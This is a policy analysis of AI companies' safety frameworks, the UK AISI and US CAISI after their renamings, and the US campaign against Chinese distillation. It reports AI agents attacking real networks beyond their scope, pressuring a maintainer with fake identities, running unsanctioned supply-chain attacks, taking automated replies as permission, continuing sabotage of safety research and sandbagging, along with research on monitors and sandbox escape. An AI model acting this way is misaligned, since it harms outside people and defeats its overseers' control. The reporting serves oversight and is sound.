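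OpenAI has since described an approach that relies heavily on containment in the early stages. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxing as the main measure for research and puts alignment testing under internal deployment. The sandbox therefore has to work while the developer still knows relatively little about the model's tendencies. Testing alignment earlier would help, but further training might then change the model.

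### How twelve frameworks scored

Perhaps only a few companies pair firm security duties with vague duties about misalignment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared more companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

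A good framework, by their standard, links a measurable sign of danger to a measurable safeguard. Google's rule that a model able to replace a research team should have SL4 security comes close to this. Its rule that a stealthy model should pose an acceptable risk is further from it, because outsiders can't measure what is "acceptable".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

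The two groups of criteria that bear most directly on theft and misalignment are containment and assurance. Containment covers information security against theft and self-exfiltration. Assurance covers affirmative evidence that a model is safe when containment and restrictions on its use would not be enough. Both belong to the category of risk treatment, where the median was 21%. That category also includes safeguards against misuse, so the strength of containment and assurance can't be compared using its median.

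Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards, so the weakness on misalignment appears to be general. Most companies also did little to look for unknown risks, and none defined clearly how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues didn't include information security among these common failings, which suggests that security commitments were usually stronger. They may still not have been strong, since the median for risk treatment as a whole was 21%.

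The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a company with excellent security and a brief framework would score badly. They reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. Containment includes self-exfiltration, so a high score for it doesn't necessarily mean that a company worries more about spies than about its own models. Assurance scores don't measure alignment work alone, because a safety case can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that the safeguards around it would hold, without showing that its aims are good. The grades also predate Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's August changes.

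### Why the security promises are more concrete

One explanation is that companies can borrow security standards, as Google and OpenAI both did. The grades partly support this. The best practices of all 12 companies combined would score 75% for governance, where other industries provide plenty of models, but only 39% for risk analysis, where AI developers still have to invent many of the methods. However, the median score for governance was only 20%, so most companies still don't write the good commitments that established practices make possible.

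Another explanation is that there is no agreed way to measure alignment. OpenAI's latest proposal seems to face this problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, OpenAI wants developers to show that people can monitor a model well enough before developers make it more capable, but doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

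OpenAI can't promise that a model has good values because it has no way to measure them, but it could have made other promises. In 2025 it could have written a rule that staff must pause a suspicious model after 30 minutes, which requires no theory of alignment. Imperfect measurements can also be good enough for a decision. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

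Self-interest probably explains much of the rest. A company that loses its weights loses an expensive asset to a competitor, so it has good reason to guard them even without a safety framework, and promising to do so requires little extra of it. Most of the harm from a misaligned model might fall on other people, and a promise to stop using the model could cost the company a great deal. The timing of OpenAI's changes fits this explanation, since its monitoring rules became precise within weeks of its own agents carrying out a break-in that damaged its reputation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had never been monitoring the model that escaped.

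Self-interest also has limits as a motive for security. It is enough to make a company invest in good security, but SL4 would slow the company's research, and much of the benefit would go to the public. Google therefore recommends SL4 to the whole field without promising to adopt it alone. Companies seem readiest to make firm promises about measures that impose little burden and protect the company itself, and more security measures than alignment measures fit that description.

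Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body for AI safety by early 2027. If that body writes usable standards for monitoring and testing misaligned models, companies will no longer be able to justify vague promises by saying there are no standards to adopt.

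## The UK and US safety institutes after they were renamed

AI companies lack agreed standards for testing misaligned models, and governments could help to write them. Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute that might do so. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name. The British institute has since published much more on misalignment. The American institute has a far smaller budget and its remit doesn't include misalignment, though it can address part of the problem through cybersecurity.

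### What ministers changed in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI under either name). The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

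All of those examples involve a person using AI to do harm, so the Center for AI Policy understandably thought that the new remit required a human culprit. Ten days later, Kyle described the remit more broadly in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said that AISI would be critical to dealing with those risks. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, although he presented it as a future risk.

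The UK institute's remit no longer includes bias. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the 2025 version a significant departure from that mandate, which is fair as far as bias is concerned. Kyle replied that AISI's work had never centred on bias and that other programmes in his department dealt with it.

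Neither the announcement nor the statement mentions stolen weights. Kyle was thinking of people who would use AI for crime or against the country, so the British case can show whether a more general security label pushes misalignment aside, but not whether fear of theft does.

### AISI's work before and after

AISI's blog gives a rough measure of its attention. It published 97 posts between February 2024 and late October 2026, which the table classifies based on their titles and one-line summaries. Misalignment covers posts on alignment research, models acting against instructions or users' wishes, models' ability to escape control, and ways to monitor and contain them. Misuse covers posts on hacking, biology, crime, and attacks on models and their safeguards. Undated posts are dated by their place in the list, and one post about both problems is counted twice.

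| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and control | 1 (4%) | 19 (26%) |
| Misuse and attacks | 3 (12%) | 21 (29%) |
| Other, such as tools and partnerships | 21 | 33 |
| All posts | 25 | 72 |

Both kinds of work grew, so the British record is evidence against displacement, at least of attention. Sorting the posts takes some judgement. The table puts a post on sycophancy (models telling users what they want to hear) and one on whether chatbots admit to being AI under "other", and moving them would bring the misalignment total to 21. Blog posts are also a crude measure, and in its first year AISI wrote mostly about its own progress and partnerships. But it clearly didn't abandon misalignment after the renaming. None of the 97 titles and summaries mentions weight theft, and only two posts concern Chinese models, both about the models' hacking ability.

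AISI has also funded research on misalignment. In February 2026 it announced that its Alignment Project would fund 60 research projects, and that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. AISI's Control Red Team looks for weaknesses in the monitors that AI companies run on their own models. Other AISI researchers have compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and built a test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

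In April 2026 AISI examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and tested whether they would continue sabotage already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that its tests covered only some kinds of misaligned behaviour, so a score of zero isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

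### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a hacking exercise, which were supposed to attack only simulated networks, had targeted real ones.

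The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

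These figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need this instruction.

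It is still unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thought everything was part of the exercise would be less worrying than one that knew it was deceiving a person, though the maintainer faced the same attack either way.

AISI's security monitoring detected the agents because it checked for suspicious data transfers, which a company would also do to catch thieves. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, without having to determine what the agents believed, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it requires evaluators to justify internet access. In October it published an investigation of the "alignment failures" behind the incident, so it treated the incident as more than a security lapse.

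### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI's next test drew on lessons from earlier incidents and took place entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others.

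Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Asking for permission doesn't protect anyone if the model will accept almost any answer, even though it makes the model look more cautious.

Part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect skill, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that its inclinations differ too. OpenAI's usual filters against such attacks were off. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI also notes that a test built on past incidents cannot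 find new kinds of failure.

AISI's ordinary work on hacking also matters for misalignment. On 1 December 2026 it reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that the models started in a better position than AISI intended. A model with such skills would still be harder to confine, whether a criminal was using it or it was acting on its own. The table above counts such work only as misuse, so it understates how much of it is relevant to control.

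### The American remit and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government and help it develop voluntary standards. It would also test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign models, monitor international competition in AI and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

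Lutnick mentioned neither misalignment nor loss of control. He asked CAISI to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. An American model that deceived its own developers would be covered only as a cybersecurity risk or under a general reference to threats in systems from the US and abroad.

The word "demonstrable" makes this harder, because much misalignment research looks for dangers before anyone has demonstrated them. Agents that break into real companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, now easily meet that standard, but a model that quietly skewed research results would be much harder to fit within it.

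Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in both preventing theft and researching AI control. Under the plan, the defence and homeland security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies would help American developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. The plan also proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

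The plan justifies this research partly on military grounds. Commanders can't safely use a model where lives are at stake if experts can't explain its behaviour. This reason is narrower than fear of losing control, but a method for reading a model's internal computations would be just as useful to someone with the broader concern. The plan's requests show that the administration wanted work on both problems, but without a budget for the programme they don't show how much it would do on either.

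### What CAISI has done with its remit

When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It gave no breakdown by subject, so outsiders can't count how many concerned hacking, biology or misaligned behaviour, as they can for Britain. Developers often supply CAISI with models that have weakened safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. There may be good security reasons for classified testing, but researchers elsewhere can't use a discovery about misalignment that stays classified.

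In late 2024 the two institutes jointly evaluated two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models alongside American ones. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This suggests that CAISI's public work has moved towards evaluating rivals' models, as Lutnick asked. Its unpublished work may differ, since it has agreements to test American companies' models before release.

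CAISI also has a much smaller budget, about $10 million a year or an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Alignment Project's £27 million, which includes money from AISI's partners, is more than three times CAISI's annual budget.

CAISI has not had stable leadership either. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. The government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

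CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might bring test results closer to decision-makers. It could also leave a small centre with fewer experienced staff just as it takes on a larger role in testing models before release.

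### Whether the security label helped or hurt

Some people thought the new names protected the institutes' existing work. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American change as the continuation of a "core mission under a new name" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support. In Britain, Kyle said that AISI's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Officials announcing a reorganisation have a reason to stress continuity, but AISI's later work on misalignment largely supports Kyle and Hogarth.

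It is unclear whether the new name protected any work in Britain. The institute dropped bias and free speech, the subjects most likely to attract political attacks, which might have made its other work easier to defend. But there is no good evidence that the alignment research was in danger, and it might have grown under the old name as models became more capable. The threat was more obvious in the United States, where Lutnick was hostile to the old standards. CAISI survived, but its remit no longer mentioned misalignment.

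Critics thought the renamings would narrow what the institutes could study. Carvao (2025) saw the US renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness, and he was largely right about the remit. In Britain, AI Now (2025) saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as part of a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that the models themselves had security flaws. That objection is about where governments deploy AI, so AISI could do excellent research on misalignment without answering it.

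AISI kept its work on misalignment after putting "security" in its name, while the American centre, renamed for "standards and innovation", lost that work. This suggests that security language does not by itself drive out work on misalignment. Differences in budgets and in what each government wanted explain the contrast better, although Trump's return to office a few months before the American renaming makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new remit.

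A government that wants investment from AI companies may also hesitate to publicise their failures. On the day Kyle renamed AISI, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth and public services. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. So far, the relationship hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable findings about Anthropic, since its report on the July incident attributed 17 of the 19 actions to an Anthropic model.

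AISI has still warned ministers about loss of control since it was renamed. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

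Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants human control of AI to be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI will publish details of new international standards for other governments to discuss.

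## The US campaign against Chinese copying of AI models

Nine days before AISI warned Burnham that AI might outpace human oversight, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The US government had spent much of the year acting on that belief. Prosecutors had tried a former Google engineer, three security agencies had accused six Chinese companies by name, and members of Congress had proposed sanctions and new standards.

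Officials tend to use the word "theft" for very different acts. The engineer took documents, while the companies asked American models questions and trained their own models on the answers. None of these accusations involves stolen weights, the main concern of RAND's first report and AI 2027.

### Secrets: the Ding case

The best-documented theft is the one by Linwei Ding, whose indictment Aschenbrenner had cited. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his own cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer,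 but the department does not mention any model weights. Someone with money and engineers could use the pages to build a better data centre for training large models.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence of this. The order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerns what Ding knew or intended while he was taking the files. Some of the evidence about his motives dates from late 2023, months after the uploads ended, when he applied to a Shanghai talent programme and promised to help China's computing infrastructure reach international standards.

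The trade-secret convictions stood, although Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day short of 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft.

The US government is still pursuing the link to China. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four other Chinese firms. One was the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which the department says gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied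 to ex-Google engineer* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Defences designed to protect model weights would not have helped Google much here. With uploads limited to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy out, but Ding's files would take only about eight minutes if they came to 500 megabytes. An alarm on uploads to personal accounts might have caught him.

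### Weights: few known cases

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their models' weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that a theft by China could immediately erase the American lead, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. In a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper adds that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. The companies did not immediately respond.

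RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks fits that description. Another nearly occurred in April 2026, when a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking skills. But Defense One (2026) describes them accessing the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying weights leaves the original in place, companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a loss, and an intelligence agency that finds a theft may classify it. Still, the behaviour of Chinese developers suggests that they did not have the best American weights, at least early in 2026. A company that could run Claude on its own computers would have little need to open thousands of fake accounts to ask it questions. This is only modest evidence, because a spy agency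 might hold stolen weights without sharing them.

Khanna's letters could settle some of this if the companies answer, but by Alper's account he asks about hostile outsiders, not about models that try to copy themselves out. Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had earlier written to nine companies about Chinese espionage, insider threats, the security of model information and reports to the government, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The security staff who answer such letters could use the same logs to report a model's own attempts to copy itself out, so asking for this would be an easy way for Congress to get information about misalignment.

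### Outputs: how distillation works

Most of the campaign concerns distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, defines it as prompting one AI model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The first model is often called the teacher and the second the student. A company that wants to distil a competitor's model without permission would go about it roughly as follows:

1. It opens accounts with the teacher's developer, or buys access from a reseller that hides who the customer is.
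2. It writes a great many prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as finding faults in software.
3. It stores the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards the bad ones.
4. It trains the student to give the same answers to the same prompts.

In the last step, the student is given a prompt and assigns a probability to each successive word (strictly, each token) of the teacher's answer. The training program computes a penalty for each word, −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is 1.61 if the student gave the word a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. After enough examples, the student tends to answer even new prompts as the teacher would. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers and reward the student for high marks.

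Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another developer's model without permission breaks that developer's terms of use, but it differs from weight theft in ways that matter for safety. A weight thief gets an exact copy, with every ability and hidden flaw, while a distiller trains a new model with its own weights and needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good student model to start from. Because the student learns only from what appears in the teacher's answers, a deceptive teacher might pass on some of its habits, or none that anyone would notice.

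Weight theft and distillation also require different defences. SL5 protects the weights by physically limiting outgoing data, but a company that sells access to a model has to send answers to its customers. It could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still have the model's capabilities copied through distillation. The company can cut off a distiller's access, but it cannot take back the answers already collected.

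### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic, one of the targets, gave the most detailed public account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
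| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and payment patterns, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

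Anthropic's claims are specific, and it can see its own logs. OpenAI and Google described similar activity the same month, and the campaigns Google described involved more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fox News. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's attributions largely on trust, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

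The counts also don't show how much the copying helped. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would total 33 billion tokens, well under 1% of the trillions that large models train on. But a small amount of excellent reasoning can still matter a great deal late in training, when a developer is teaching a model to solve problems. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer.

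### From the Kratsios memo to the joint advisory

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. He named no companies. He admitted that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times quotes him, but said they could look comparable on selected benchmarks at much lower cost.

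In the memo, the government promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, work out best practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memo was not binding and announced no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would require the government to publish a list of distillers and consider sanctions against them.

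Neither text condemns distillation as such. In July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to large, covert campaigns against proprietary technology. Chinese companies aren't the only ones that distill competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

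On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, made the accusation much more specific. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

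The agencies may have intelligence that supports all of this, but one passage conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case their dates are wrong. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the list as proof.

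None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's open models. These replies deny the charge in general terms without addressing the individual accounts or models.

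| Claim | Who vouches for it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | A jury and a judge | Proved in court |
| He meant to benefit China's government | A jury, but not the judge | Overturned, with an appeal pending |
| Three Chinese developers distilled Claude | Anthropic, from its own logs | Detailed, but outsiders can't check it |
| Distillation is the core of six companies' AI work | NSA, CISA and FBI | Asserted |
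| China's government probably knew | NSA, CISA and FBI | Asserted, and Beijing rejects the advisory |

"Awareness" is also a much weaker charge than direction, because a government can know that its companies are breaking an American firm's terms of use without having told them to. Prosecutors have had to prove only one of these claims about Beijing in court, the one in the Ding case, and so far they have failed.

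### Whether copying strips out safeguards

Officials give a safety reason for the campaign. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they produce, according to ASIS International. Anthropic claims, more cautiously, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Anthropic's version is plausible because of how distillation works. A company that collects millions of answers about coding gets very few examples of Claude refusing to help with a biological weapon, so the model it trains on those answers has little chance to learn when to refuse. That model might still become good at hacking or chemistry, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone can use that ability.

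Kratsios's version needs evidence of intent, and the public accusations offer little. They don't compare how often the distilled models and their teachers refuse dangerous requests. A Chinese developer can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic caught DeepSeek having Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Those are the Communist Party's safeguards, not Anthropic's, but they show that a distiller can choose which restrictions to teach. Kratsios mixes politics with safety too, complaining in the same sentence that distillers undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

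This argument is mostly about misuse. It also supports a narrower worry about misalignment, which is that a company that can copy abilities cheaply will have capable models before it has done the slow work of finding out how they behave. The House report says the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a good reason to study them closely, and it applies equally to American models.

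### What the countermeasures do to safety work

The agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These measures would do little about a misaligned model that nobody is copying, and two of them could make such a model harder to study.

According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are huge volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on a few abilities. An independent evaluation of a model looks much the same, since testers send thousands of similar prompts to measure one tendency accurately. A developer that secretly degrades its answers to suspicious accounts could therefore spoil the results of an outside safety test without the testers knowing. It would also have built a system that deliberately underperforms for users flagged as suspicious,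 which is the kind of behaviour AISI's researchers are trying to detect in misaligned models. Developers could avoid most of the problem by registering testers and guaranteeing them unaltered answers.

Distillers particularly want a model's step-by-step reasoning, which gives developers a reason to hide it from customers. People who look for signs of deception in models also want to see this reasoning. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. The stricter checks are understandable, but they will inconvenience some honest researchers.

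Sharing intelligence between companies could help with misalignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they limit what they share for fear of antitrust law. One organisation, which employs the writer of the Just Security article, has asked regulators to confirm that narrow cooperation on distillation "and other AI security risks" is legal. If regulators agreed and read that phrase broadly, companies could also use the forum to warn each other that a model had deceived its testers or attacked its sandbox.

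### How many months the campaign could buy

In October 2026, Representative George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. Whitesides argued that preventing theft serves safety because each month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", MeriTalk reports.

The bill would direct NIST to define distillation attacks and work with companies on voluntary standards for stopping them. NIST would have to start within 180 days of enactment. The bill sets no deadline for establishing the standards, but NIST would have to publish them within a year of doing so. The bill would also create a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators to develop voluntary standards for using AI in defence. Better defences for power grids and hospitals would help against misaligned agents as well as foreign hackers. MeriTalk's account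 of the bill describes no requirement that anyone use the extra months to find out whether a model is safe.

The length of the American lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the estimate is also a rough guide to how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch combines many benchmark scores into a single index, then measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. The estimate predates Kimi K3 and covers only released models, not those that developers in either country have in-house. If distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real work, as Kratsios suggests, the true gap may be longer.

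The seven-month lag existed while the alleged copying was going on, so the campaign would gain only the extra delay that comes from ending it. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese developers would have been ten months behind relying on their own work, ending all distillation would gain three months. If they would have been eight months behind, it would gain one. DeepSeek's more efficient algorithms suggest that at least some Chinese progress is home-grown, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. The gain would be large if distillation is the core of Chinese AI, as some officials say, and close to nothing if China is as self-reliant as Beijing claims.

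If the lag grows from seven months to ten, American developers gain three months of lead once. Contrary to what Whitesides's remark suggests, they don't gain another three with each new model. A developer that pauses for three months to study a model uses up the extra lead. The gain is still worth having because three months allows a good deal of testing, but it would not be enough for a safety problem that takes years to solve.

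A single theft of weights, by contrast, could eliminate the entire seven-month lead. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger than the case for acting against distillation, even though nearly all of the public evidence and most of the official activity concern distillation.

### Who has to use the time for safety

The campaign's measures impose almost no duties on the developers who would benefit. Kratsios promised them help, and the agencies advised them to protect their products. The model theft bill, as Just Security describes it, calls for assessments, a public list and possible sanctions, all aimed at the distillers. The House report's recommendations appear under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", and none of the headings concerns the safety of American models. The firmest connection between having a lead and safety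 is Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while the company clearly has a significant lead, but the campaign includes no request for other companies to promise the same.

This is more a missed opportunity than clear evidence of displacement. The NSA and the FBI would be hunting foreign spies regardless of the state of alignment research, and there is no sign that anyone cut work on misalignment to carry out the campaign. The AI Cyber Defense Act could make the two compete for staff, because NIST houses the small centre that used to be CAISI. If NIST gave that centre the work on distillation without more staff, its testers would have less time to examine American models.

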